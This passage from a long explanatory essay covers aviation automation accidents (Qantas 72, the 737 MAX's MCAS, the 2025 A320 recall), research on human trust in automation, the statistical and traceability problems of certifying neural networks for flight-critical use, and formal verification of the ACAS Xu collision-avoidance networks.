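The flaw in the original software got through peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests. The computers followed their specification, but the specification was wrong for a pattern of data that its designers had not fully considered. Written rules made the software's behaviour traceable but did not ensure that anyone would foresee it.

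The design still met the certification standard. The ATSB judged the failure hazardous rather than catastrophic, and hazardous conditions may occur about once in 10 million flight hours. The A330 and A340 fleets had flown over 28 million hours with one such event:

1 ÷ 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

That is about a third of the permitted rate. But a single event is weak evidence of the true rate, and the record is statistically compatible with a rate of up to 1.7 in 10 million, which is above the limit.

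### The 737 MAX: how an assumption about pilots set the design

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail. It moved the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second. If the pilot countered the movement with the trim switches on the control column, MCAS could start again five seconds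 after the pilot released them.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On both flights, that sensor gave a false high reading soon after take-off. The crews got a stall warning that shook the control column, and speed and altitude readings that disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS also began pushing the nose down.

The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the crew lost control, about 12 minutes after take-off. The Ethiopian crew had about six minutes. They followed part of Boeing's procedure and cut the electric power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

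The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut the power to the stabiliser and flew on to their destination, with a third pilot in the cockpit. So a crew could respond correctly, but Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that crews would do so reliably.

Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major hazard. According to Shepardson (2019) of Reuters, the company's assessments assumed that pilots would take "immediate and appropriate" corrective action. Boeing expected them to recognise the movement, pull back on the control column, use the trim switches and, if the movement continued, cut power to the trim system. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, and that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds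 in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. Within ten seconds it moves the full 2.5 degrees, and the pilot needs much more force on the controls to hold the aircraft steady.

The assumed pilot response also affected the hardware. The ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe does not apply to a condition graded major, so a single sensor was acceptable. If the analysis had allowed for crews who failed to respond in time, the condition would have been catastrophic, and a design that depended on one sensor could not have passed. Boeing relied on pilots to make the single-sensor design acceptable, even though that design made it more likely that they would have to step in.

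*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), addressed this reasoning rather than the pilots' conduct. The NTSB found that the crews had not responded as the hazard assessments assumed, and that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots. Aerospace America reported that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced all the alerts that a false sensor reading would set off. A test pilot who sees only the stabiliser move has an easier problem than a crew whose control column is also shaking and whose instruments show conflicting readings.

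Regulators worldwide grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors. Shepardson reports that the FAA's deputy administrator told Congress the system would not operate if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would normally activate only once. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots.

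The NTSB, which can recommend rule changes but not make them, sent the FAA seven recommendations. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), they included similar reassessments for most other airliners and "robust tools and methods" to check assumptions about how pilots will respond. Congress addressed those assumptions in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which directs the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information to the agency, including details of systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command.

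The change in FAA guidance is less clear-cut, because the agency's 2024 guidance on system safety still lets a manufacturer count on the crew to respond to a recognisable warning. Someone then has to judge what an ordinary crew would recognise while several alarms are sounding.

### The A320 recall: a software update and a few seconds

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost altitude. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*, citing French investigators, reports that the drop lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout, according to an EASA statement that The Flying Engineer quotes, so the pilots had no disconnection to alert them, unlike the crews of the two A330s. The JetBlue pilots diverted to Tampa. *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), by the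 law firm Clyde & Co, reports 15 injuries and says that in the worst case the fault could have moved the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, far enough to overstress the aircraft's structure.

A pilot could do little in those few seconds. The main response came on the ground four weeks later, when Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025) identifies the affected part as one version of the elevator aileron computer, which helps to control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) cites industry sources who said that about 6,000 aircraft, more than half the global fleet, needed a software change.

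High-energy particles can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The ATSB had described this hazard in its report on Qantas 72. It could not establish whether a particle had triggered the sensor unit's fault, but noted that no specific certification requirement covered the risk.

EASA (2026) says that a software update had made the A320's computer susceptible to radiation. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety engineers, one contributor suggests that a new condition in a program could be more sensitive to a flipped bit than the older code was. The contributor also links to a trade press report that the update was meant to protect against loss of control, but warns that the article may be misleading in places. If the report is right, a change intended to make the aircraft safer introduced the fault. In 2026 EASA replaced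 the emergency directive with one that gives airlines other ways to comply.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

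Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to both jobs. They find it hard to stay alert for long while watching a display on which almost nothing happens. They also lose skills that they do not use, yet an operator who takes over during a failure needs more skill than usual. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in training, because operators get so little practice on the job.

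Air France 447 fits this description closely. The autopilot had done nearly all the flying at cruising altitude, where the margin between too slow and too fast is narrow. It then disconnected in turbulence, at night, leaving the aircraft to pilots who had hardly ever flown by hand at that altitude. Qantas 72 fits less well. Its captain flew accurately throughout, and more manual practice would not have shortened the two seconds in which the aircraft did not respond to his inputs.

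Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested the claim about monitoring in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers used a computer that simulated some of a pilot's work. They steered to keep a marker on target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sometimes the automation missed a malfunction, which the volunteers were supposed to notice and correct.

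The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, while for others the automation switched every ten minutes between catching 87.5 per cent of malfunctions and catching 56.25 per cent. Volunteers with constant automation noticed about 33 per cent of its failures, compared with about 82 per cent for those whose automation varied. In a second experiment, volunteers had only the gauges to watch and the problem of missed failures largely disappeared, which suggests that it came from how people divided their attention between tasks.

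The result does not transfer directly to airliners, because the volunteers were not airline pilots and even the better automation missed one malfunction in eight, a rate no regulator would accept in a critical system. Real failures are far rarer, though, so pilots have even less reason to expect one.

The evidence that pilots have lost their manual flying skills is mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. If this holds more widely, pilots would need practice in working out what has failed as well as extra hand-flying.

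### Trusting the right part of the aircraft

Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its usual vocabulary in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse means relying on automation when one should not, for example by failing to check it. Disuse means ignoring or switching off automation that would help, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Abuse means designers automating a task without considering how it will affect the people who work with it.

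A pilot can misuse one automated aid and disuse another within a minute. On Air France 447, the flight director, a pair of display bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, vanished and then reappeared. When the stall warning began, the bars indicated a slight climb. The BEA thinks the flight director probably influenced the copilot, who may have trusted it without checking. He did not act effectively on the stall warning, which was genuine. He had some reason to doubt it, because brief, apparently irrelevant stall warnings were common when A330s lost their speed readings.

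Lee and See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than more trust. They added that trust should be specific, so that a person can distrust one component without distrusting the whole system, and revise that judgement as conditions change.

The Qantas captain's case shows how hard it is to judge whether to rely on automation when information is poor. After the first autopilot disconnected, he engaged the second, then switched it off 15 seconds later because the procedure for unreliable speed readings required it. Flying by hand for the rest of the flight added to his workload. The ATSB later established that the fault would not have affected the second autopilot, although using it would not have prevented the dives. In hindsight this was disuse, but at the time the captain had seen false warnings and an aircraft that dived by itself, and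 he could not tell which parts still worked.

The Lion Air crew had even less information. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so they did not know the system existed and could not judge how far to trust it. A warning that names the failed component would do more to help pilots calibrate their trust than general advice to trust automation less, and it would have helped on at least three of the flights described here.

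### The accidents that automation prevents

Accident reports are a biased sample of what automation does. Investigators write hundreds of pages about an autopilot that disconnected over the Atlantic, but they don't write reports on flights where the autopilot held altitude and the pilots landed safely.

Automation has also had visible benefits. Until the 1970s, airline crews regularly flew working aircraft into hillsides they could not see. Such accidents became much rarer after regulators required systems that warn of approaching ground, although better radar and navigation also helped. When a US Airways A320 lost both engines over New York in January 2009 and came down in the Hudson River, the captain could pull the stick fully back without stalling because the computers limited the angle of attack. All 155 people on board survived. Air France 447 lost this kind of protection when its speed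 readings failed, and aboard Qantas 72 the same kind of protection acted on false data.

Airbus's accident statistics show that airliners with such protection have fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than the previous generation. Airbus has an interest in that finding, and the newer aircraft also differ in their engines, displays and crew training. Even so, removing the automation because of these four cases would probably cause more deaths than it prevented.

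Accidents that pilots prevent when automation fails are harder to count, since a failure that a crew handles well may leave little trace. The sensor unit that failed on Qantas 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. The crew switched it off after about half an hour, engineers tested it and found nothing wrong, and it went back into service. The ATSB thought this was reasonable given the information available. It also found that equipment makers generally hear about a problem only when an airline removes the unit and sends it back. A manufacturer may therefore lack the data to show how often its automation needs a pilot.

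## The unpredictability argument and the FAA's 2024 roadmap

The usual objection to AI in the cockpit is that it is too unpredictable to certify, although regulators have kept conventional software there despite failures such as the one on Qantas 72. A pseudonymous contributor to a pilots' forum, tdracer, writes that the FAA is on record as refusing to certify any level A or B flight-critical software that includes AI. The reason, according to the post, is that "unpredictability is the exact opposite of what you want in aircraft avionics".

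The argument is stronger when it concerns evidence:

1. A manufacturer must show that a flight-critical function fails catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours.
2. Testing alone cannot show this.
3. Regulators therefore rest their approval on tracing the system's behaviour to its requirements.
4. Nobody can trace a trained network's behaviour in that way.
5. So regulators cannot now approve a trained network for such a function.

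The FAA's roadmap of July 2024 supports most of these steps, but the agency treats the conclusion as temporary.

### How much testing one in a billion would take

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of getting through T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ must make the test long enough that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

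e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

For a rate of one failure per billion hours, T is 3 billion hours. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would log 876,000 hours a year, so they would need about 3,400 years. T is very different for the other grades of failure.

| Failure condition | Software level | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying without pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 3,000 | 30 hours |
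| Major | C | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | B | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

A manufacturer could plausibly collect the evidence for level C, but no one will run a test fleet for 34 years. A successful airliner can accumulate 30 million hours in service, but it carries passengers during those hours. The A330 and A340 had nearly reached that total by the time of the Qantas 72 investigation.

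Butler and Finelli of NASA came to the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They set a stricter target, one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight, and calculated how long a tester would wait for the first failure. With 100 copies of the system on test, the wait is 11,415 years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

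Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester should believe after a perfect test. If the tester starts with no opinion about the system, then after t₀ hours without a failure the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of a million more is about one in a thousand. A tester who already has good reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but nearly all of that confidence has to come from those reasons rather than from the test. In one example, a tester can conclude after 1,000 hours that the system will probably last a million only if they believed roughly that before the test began.

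Littlewood and Strigini point out that test results predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use, which limits what simulation can show. Ten thousand computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, could simulate 3 billion hours in about four months. But the simulator would have to include events that occur once in a billion hours, at about the right frequency, and some of those have never happened.

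A manufacturer might instead let several imperfect programs vote, as the Trident's three channels did. This works only if the programs rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Three networks trained on similar pictures of runways might also fail together.

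Testing also can't easily rule out such joint failures. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, independently of one another, two of them should fail together about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a tester would need over 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of noticing the difference.

### Where the trace breaks

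Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable that regulators quantify other risks but exempt software errors from the one-in-a-billion limit. Instead of holding software to that limit, regulators accept development assurance, which includes tracing each requirement to code and tests.

Engineers building a conventional runway detector follow that chain. They start from the requirement to find the runway in a camera image and divide it into smaller ones, such as finding straight edges, checking that they converge with distance and rejecting roads. A programmer writes code for each, and a reviewer can check that the smaller requirements cover the original one. With a neural network, training replaces those intermediate steps. The FAA writes that "those links are broken", because the designer can't derive requirements that describe the network's inner workings or show that such requirements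 cover the original one.

Conventional methods still apply below the break. Once training has fixed the weights, the network is a mathematical function, and programmers can trace the code on the aircraft's computer to the description of that function. The FAA calls this part of the work "entirely traditional". But even at level A, this work would show only that the computer runs the network as trained, not that the network recognises runways.

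The break also affects failure analysis. Engineers normally list the ways each component can go wrong and work out the effect on the aircraft. The FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance, which would leave the list incomplete.

Tracing is only one acceptable kind of evidence, though. The FAA expects the existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, but the guidance on how to comply with them is inadequate. The agency is therefore working with NASA to study an alternative called Overarching Properties. Under this approach, a developer would argue that it has specified the right behaviour (intent), that the system does what it specified (correctness) and that anything else in the system causes no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The FAA considers innocuity the hardest of these to establish for AI.

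The FAA has also told industry what it wants to know about a trained model, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an equipment supplier. This includes the expected error and the statistical confidence in it, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs. The FAA is concerned that a draft industry standard focuses on how developers work at the expense of evaluating the finished model.

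Evaluating the finished model makes sense if no one can trace how it works. However, much of the evidence from such an evaluation is statistical, so the limits on testing apply here too. That evidence could be enough at levels C and D, but at levels A and B a manufacturer would need more, such as formal verification, which proves particular properties mathematically, or run-time assurance.

### What the FAA has approved and what it has refused

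One of the roadmap's principles is to "gain experience in lower-risk applications". The FAA suggests allowing AI first in functions whose failure would have minor effects, then moving to more critical ones as it learns what evidence works. It also encourages early trials on experimental aircraft and small drones.

Collins Aerospace has taken a neural network through part of this process. Its software recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact network in place of a calculation that needs much more computing power. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, the conditions it would work in, and its training data and process, along with test results. The two sides then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the rules in an issue paper, a document that settles how a particular project will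 comply.

Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that this took more than a year of direct work with the FAA. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, said at the conference session Evans describes that the function offered no new capability and that the company wanted to test the route to certification. The case shows that the FAA does not reject all neural networks, but it is weak evidence about flight controls, since a bad recommendation on cruising altitude should do little more than waste some fuel.

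Progress on a general standard has been slow. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, dates their joint committee to 2019. Its chairman wrote in 2020 that it was working towards a means of certifying AI by autumn 2022. Bezzecchi and colleagues give a later target of mid-2026 for the first issue of the standard, which was to cover only levels C and D. The committee had not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. The line between these two pairs of levels falls where the testing time in the table above jumps from four months to 34 years, although the committee may have had other reasons for drawing it there.

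tdracer's claim of a written refusal at levels A and B does not match the roadmap, which contains no such ban. In 2024 the FAA thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years, which means between 2027 and 2029. It also uses issue papers to decide novel questions project by project, so it may have refused a particular applicant in writing. The published exclusion is European. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept only applications without level A or B machine-learned items. For a manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets, the practical effect may be much the same.

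The FAA planned to follow its roadmap with more specific policy. It intended to draft two documents by the end of 2024: a policy statement telling applicants to disclose their use of AI early, and a memo listing points to discuss with them. Position papers on particular uses were due in early 2026, and formal advisory circulars had no date. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, which could mean the policy was either finished or delayed.

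The research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work between 2021 and 2024, concludes that assurance methods and certification processes still need significant advances. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), published a month later, applies the Overarching Properties to a level A function. This research does not give manufacturers permission to install anything, but the FAA's sponsorship of it suggests that the agency has not ruled out AI at level A.

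### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call AI unpredictable may mean that its output is random, that the system changes in service, that nobody can explain what it does, or that it may fail on unfamiliar inputs. An FAA (2024) presentation to the agency's research advisers lists "adaptive", "learning", "black box" and "non-deterministic" as separate attributes. A developer can largely remove the randomness and the in-service changes by freezing the network, but this doesn't explain its behavior or prevent failures on unfamiliar inputs.

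Randomness is the easiest to deal with, since a frozen network is normally deterministic. The Air Current, an aviation news service, adds in a glossary that determinism requires suitable hardware. Some processors split a long sum among many cores and may add the parts in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Probabilities in the output also cause confusion. A network that calculates a 93 per cent chance that an image contains a runway will calculate the same figure again from the same image. Bezzecchi and colleagues say such outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable", at least for inputs similar to the training data.

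A deterministic system gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, but two approaches to the same runway never produce identical images, because the light, the angle and the dirt on the lens all differ. The crew needs to know that a slightly different image will produce a nearly identical answer, and determinism does not guarantee that.

The example tdracer gives is of a system that changed in service. A BMW had adapted its engine and gearbox to the owner's driving, and after a visit to the garage it had become, in tdracer's words, a "gutless wonder". That is a fair complaint about AI that keeps learning in service, but the FAA gives such systems a lower priority and expects them to stay in early research for more than three years. Even when a network is frozen, its surroundings can change, for instance when an airport replaces its runway lights. The manufacturer would have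 to watch for such changes, as it does with other equipment.

Opacity makes it difficult to know whether a network gets correct answers for the right reasons. Suppose every training image of a runway also shows approach lights. The network could learn to detect the lights instead of the runway, score perfectly on test images from the same airports and miss an unlit runway. An engineer would see this flaw by reading conventional code, but with a network has to suspect the problem first and then design a test for it.

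Unfamiliar inputs are the more direct danger. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, gives rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data as examples. Testing a network on a million images without an error only rules out an error rate above about three in a million, and only for images of the same kind. Butler and Finelli calculate that a control program handling ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs to meet their ten-hour target. A real system would compare successive images and could ignore a single error, but it would have more trouble with a strange shadow that misled the network for ten seconds.

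Developers therefore have to define the operating conditions and show that their data cover them. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, said at the session Evans describes that this was hard but manageable with rigour and documentation. He may be right about weather, lighting and viewing angles, which a developer can list, but conditions that nobody has thought of are harder to document.

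### Language models in the cockpit

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text, which lets it answer questions, summarise manuals or write code. In its roadmap, the FAA discusses these models only as tools for engineers. It thinks they might help to write and test software or trace requirements. They might eventually also read all the material on an aircraft's design, which is now too much for any one person, and look for gaps in the safety reports. The FAA gives this research high priority because people make mistakes in this work. It also warns that a model can produce "spurious or hallucinatory" material, and it holds companies responsible for what they submit, however they produced it.

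A language model that assisted pilots would raise all of the problems above. It usually picks each next word at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. A developer can make it always choose the most likely word, which removes most of the variation. The range of inputs is a bigger problem. A developer can describe what a runway camera will see in terms of distance, angle, weather and light, but has no comparable way to describe everything a pilot or controller might say.

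Suppose a language model listens to the radio and enters the altitude a controller assigns. If it enters 14,000 feet instead of 24,000, a pilot who has to confirm the entry may catch the mistake. If the model commands the autopilot directly, the aircraft descends toward the wrong altitude. A developer could test the model on 1,000 recorded clearances, and a perfect score would show that it makes fewer than about three errors per 1,000. If each flight had 30 clearances, that would still allow a wrong entry on about one flight in 11. The score might be good enough for an aid that the pilot checks each time, though pilots who seldom found an error would probably check less carefully.

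The first issue of the industry standard would probably not help even with the version that asks for confirmation. The Air Current reports that this issue will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the correct answer. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of unlabelled text, and developers often refine them by rewarding good answers.

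### Pilots, older software and better models

In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* in 2020, Mark Roboff, then chairman of the standards committee, pointed out that human pilots are unpredictable too, and that regulators license them without examining how their brains work. He proposed certifying AI more like a pilot, with training data replacing ground school and simulator tests replacing the check ride, the flight on which an examiner assesses a pilot.

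By the arithmetic above, though, a flawless two-hour check ride shows almost nothing about rare failures. The test works because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. A pilot who lands well in a crosswind at one airport can almost certainly recognise a runway at another, and will not mistake a shadow for a runway because a few pixels have changed. Nobody has comparable experience with neural networks. A thousand aircraft running the same network also share its weaknesses, whereas pilots' mistakes vary from person to person.

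The comparison also conflicts with the FAA's refusal to talk about trust in AI or to treat AI as a copilot. The agency wants pilots to remember that an AI system is "not another human with whom they can reason or negotiate".

Part of the objection still holds, because the limit of one in a billion does not depend on how often pilots fail at the same task. Littlewood and Strigini observe that where people are known to make many errors, as in some surgery, a moderately dependable robot could reduce the overall risk. The same could be true of some flying tasks, and a regulator that judged a network only against the fixed limit might keep a more dangerous human in place. To make that case, a manufacturer would need good figures for both human and machine, and would have to count the accidents that pilots now prevent.

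A second objection is that conventional software also surprises its designers, as Qantas 72 and the A320 recall showed. Littlewood and Strigini would agree. They cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, too rarely for testers to find. They also doubt that a good development process proves much about its next product. If a method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects and nothing else is known, their formula gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next, far below the confidence a level A function requires. In 1993 they concluded that nobody had a way to validate such reliability in complex software.

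Regulators approved the software anyway, and it has been in service for decades. The objection therefore refutes any claim that conventional software has been proved reliable to one in a billion. But conventional software is easier to repair than a neural network. After Qantas 72, Airbus could find the faulty rule and replace it. A developer who retrains a network to correct one error may change thousands of weights and introduce a different error elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even in ordinary programs a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long period without failures. Their warning applies even more to retraining a network, because no reviewer can read the change.

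The third objection is that the problem will solve itself because more capable models fail less often. Better models do help, since a pilot or backup system has far fewer misses to catch when a network misses one runway in 10,000 than when it misses one in 100. But a developer who makes a network ten times more reliable needs about ten times as much testing to prove it.

Improvement also tends to slow down, because testers find the common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control program whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Machine learning may not follow the same pattern, since more data or a larger network can remove many errors at once. But a developer that kept improving its model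 by replacing it every few months would never build a long service record for any version, and would have to repeat the safety assurance each time.

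## Collision avoidance by neural network: the ACAS Xu experiments

Formal verification could supply some of the evidence that testing can't provide at levels A and B, because it proves that a program has a property for every input in a given range. Much of the research on applying it to neural networks has used one set of small networks, built as an experiment for an aircraft collision avoidance system called ACAS Xu. Their developers had the unusual advantage of starting with a table of the answers the networks were supposed to give.

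### From written rules to a calculated table

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. Regulators require it worldwide on large passenger and cargo aircraft. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces the US requirement mainly to two midair collisions over California, in 1978 and 1986, which together killed 226 people.

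TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and works out their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. It projects both flight paths forward in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, TCAS models a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then chooses the gentlest climb or descent that still provides enough separation.

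Engineers wrote these rules by hand and added many more to deal with inaccurate sensors, varying pilot responses and encounters with several aircraft. But pilots do not always respond as the engineers expected. Over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, TCAS could have prevented the collision by telling the second crew to climb, but its rules did not allow that reversal. Engineers later added a rule for this situation.

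ACAS X, which the FAA and its partners developed as a successor to TCAS, was designed to account for uncertainty. Its designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a series of decisions in which each action affects which state is likely to come next. A state consists mainly of the positions and velocities of the two aircraft. The designers supply a model that gives the probability of each next state, and they assign penalties to the outcomes they want to avoid. A near collision carries a large penalty, and an alert carries a small one so that the system does not disturb pilots without good reason.

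A computer then finds the cheapest action in every state by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of possible collision. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 10. In a state one step before the end, doing nothing leads to a collision 5 per cent of the time, and telling the pilot to climb leads to one 1 per cent of the time. The expected costs are

no alert: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

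climb: 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 20.

The computer records "climb" as the best action and 20 as the penalty for being in that state. It then moves back another step and uses the recorded penalties to evaluate the actions there. For an early version of ACAS X, the whole calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the state once a second and looks up what to do.

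A computer calculated the ACAS X table from a model and a set of penalties that people had chosen, without training on examples. The FAA says in its AI roadmap that ACAS X replaced the TCAS rules with "weighted risk models developed through machine learning", but the technical papers do not support that description of the table. The agency may have been thinking of the statistics behind the model, or using "machine learning" loosely.

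ACAS X is a precedent in safety-critical systems for logic that no engineer wrote line by line, but not for machine learning. Its logic is a fixed table, and Kochenderfer and colleagues expected regulators to certify the table itself.

### Six hundred million numbers

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can order turns as well as climbs and descents. The table for turns has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of inputs, the table scores five advisories. These are "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and weak and strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5 and 3 degrees per second.

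The designers had already thinned the table by a factor of 180, but it still held five scores for each of 120 million combinations, or 600 million numbers. At four bytes per number, that is 2.4 gigabytes. Modern computers can easily store that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and the table had to be smaller than about 120 megabytes to fit on existing equipment.

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, explored ways to compress the table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen later trained a neural network with about 600,000 weights to reproduce the table's scores, as described in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). The network needed 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the space the table took. During training, they penalised errors that could change which advisory ranked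 best more heavily than other errors. The trained network's top-ranked advisory differed from the table's in 2 per cent of the combinations.

The network also took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. The researchers therefore divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each pairing of nine vertical separation times with five previous advisories. Each small network had the other five quantities as inputs, five scores as outputs, and six layers of 45 nodes in between, with about 11,000 weights in all. (The version that most later researchers examined has 50 nodes per layer.)

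In simulation, the first set of small networks had about 25 per cent more near collisions than the table. After the researchers changed the training data and the way they penalised errors, the rate fell to 1.451 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table. Over 10 million simulated encounters, that is a difference of about 21 near collisions, which could well be due to chance. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table, in 3.1 per cent of encounters compared with 2.7 per cent.

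Julian and colleagues acknowledged that even millions of simulations could not guarantee that the network would behave correctly in every state. Engineers can in principle check the table entry by entry, because it treats any situation between two entries like the nearest entry, but a network calculates a new answer for every point in between.

### Proving a property for every input

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties of the 45 networks. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

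A toy network shows why this simple rule helps. It has one input, x, and two nodes, which calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is the first result minus the second. Suppose a developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. There are infinitely many inputs in that range, but the developer needs to check only two cases. If x is zero or more, the second node gives zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node gives zero and the output is again x, which is below zero.

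An ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. The Reluplex program avoids checking nearly all of them. It searches for an input that would violate the property, letting nodes break their rule temporarily and then correcting them. It splits the problem into two cases at a node only when repeated corrections there fail. Katz and colleagues found that splitting at about a tenth of the nodes was often enough for the program to work out the state of all the rest.

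The search either finds an input that violates the property, which gives the developer a counterexample, or runs out of possibilities, which means the property holds throughout the range. This method can show that the network as a whole meets a requirement, although the requirement still can't be traced to individual weights. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not strictly guaranteed, because the program used rounded arithmetic.

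They checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on only one.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
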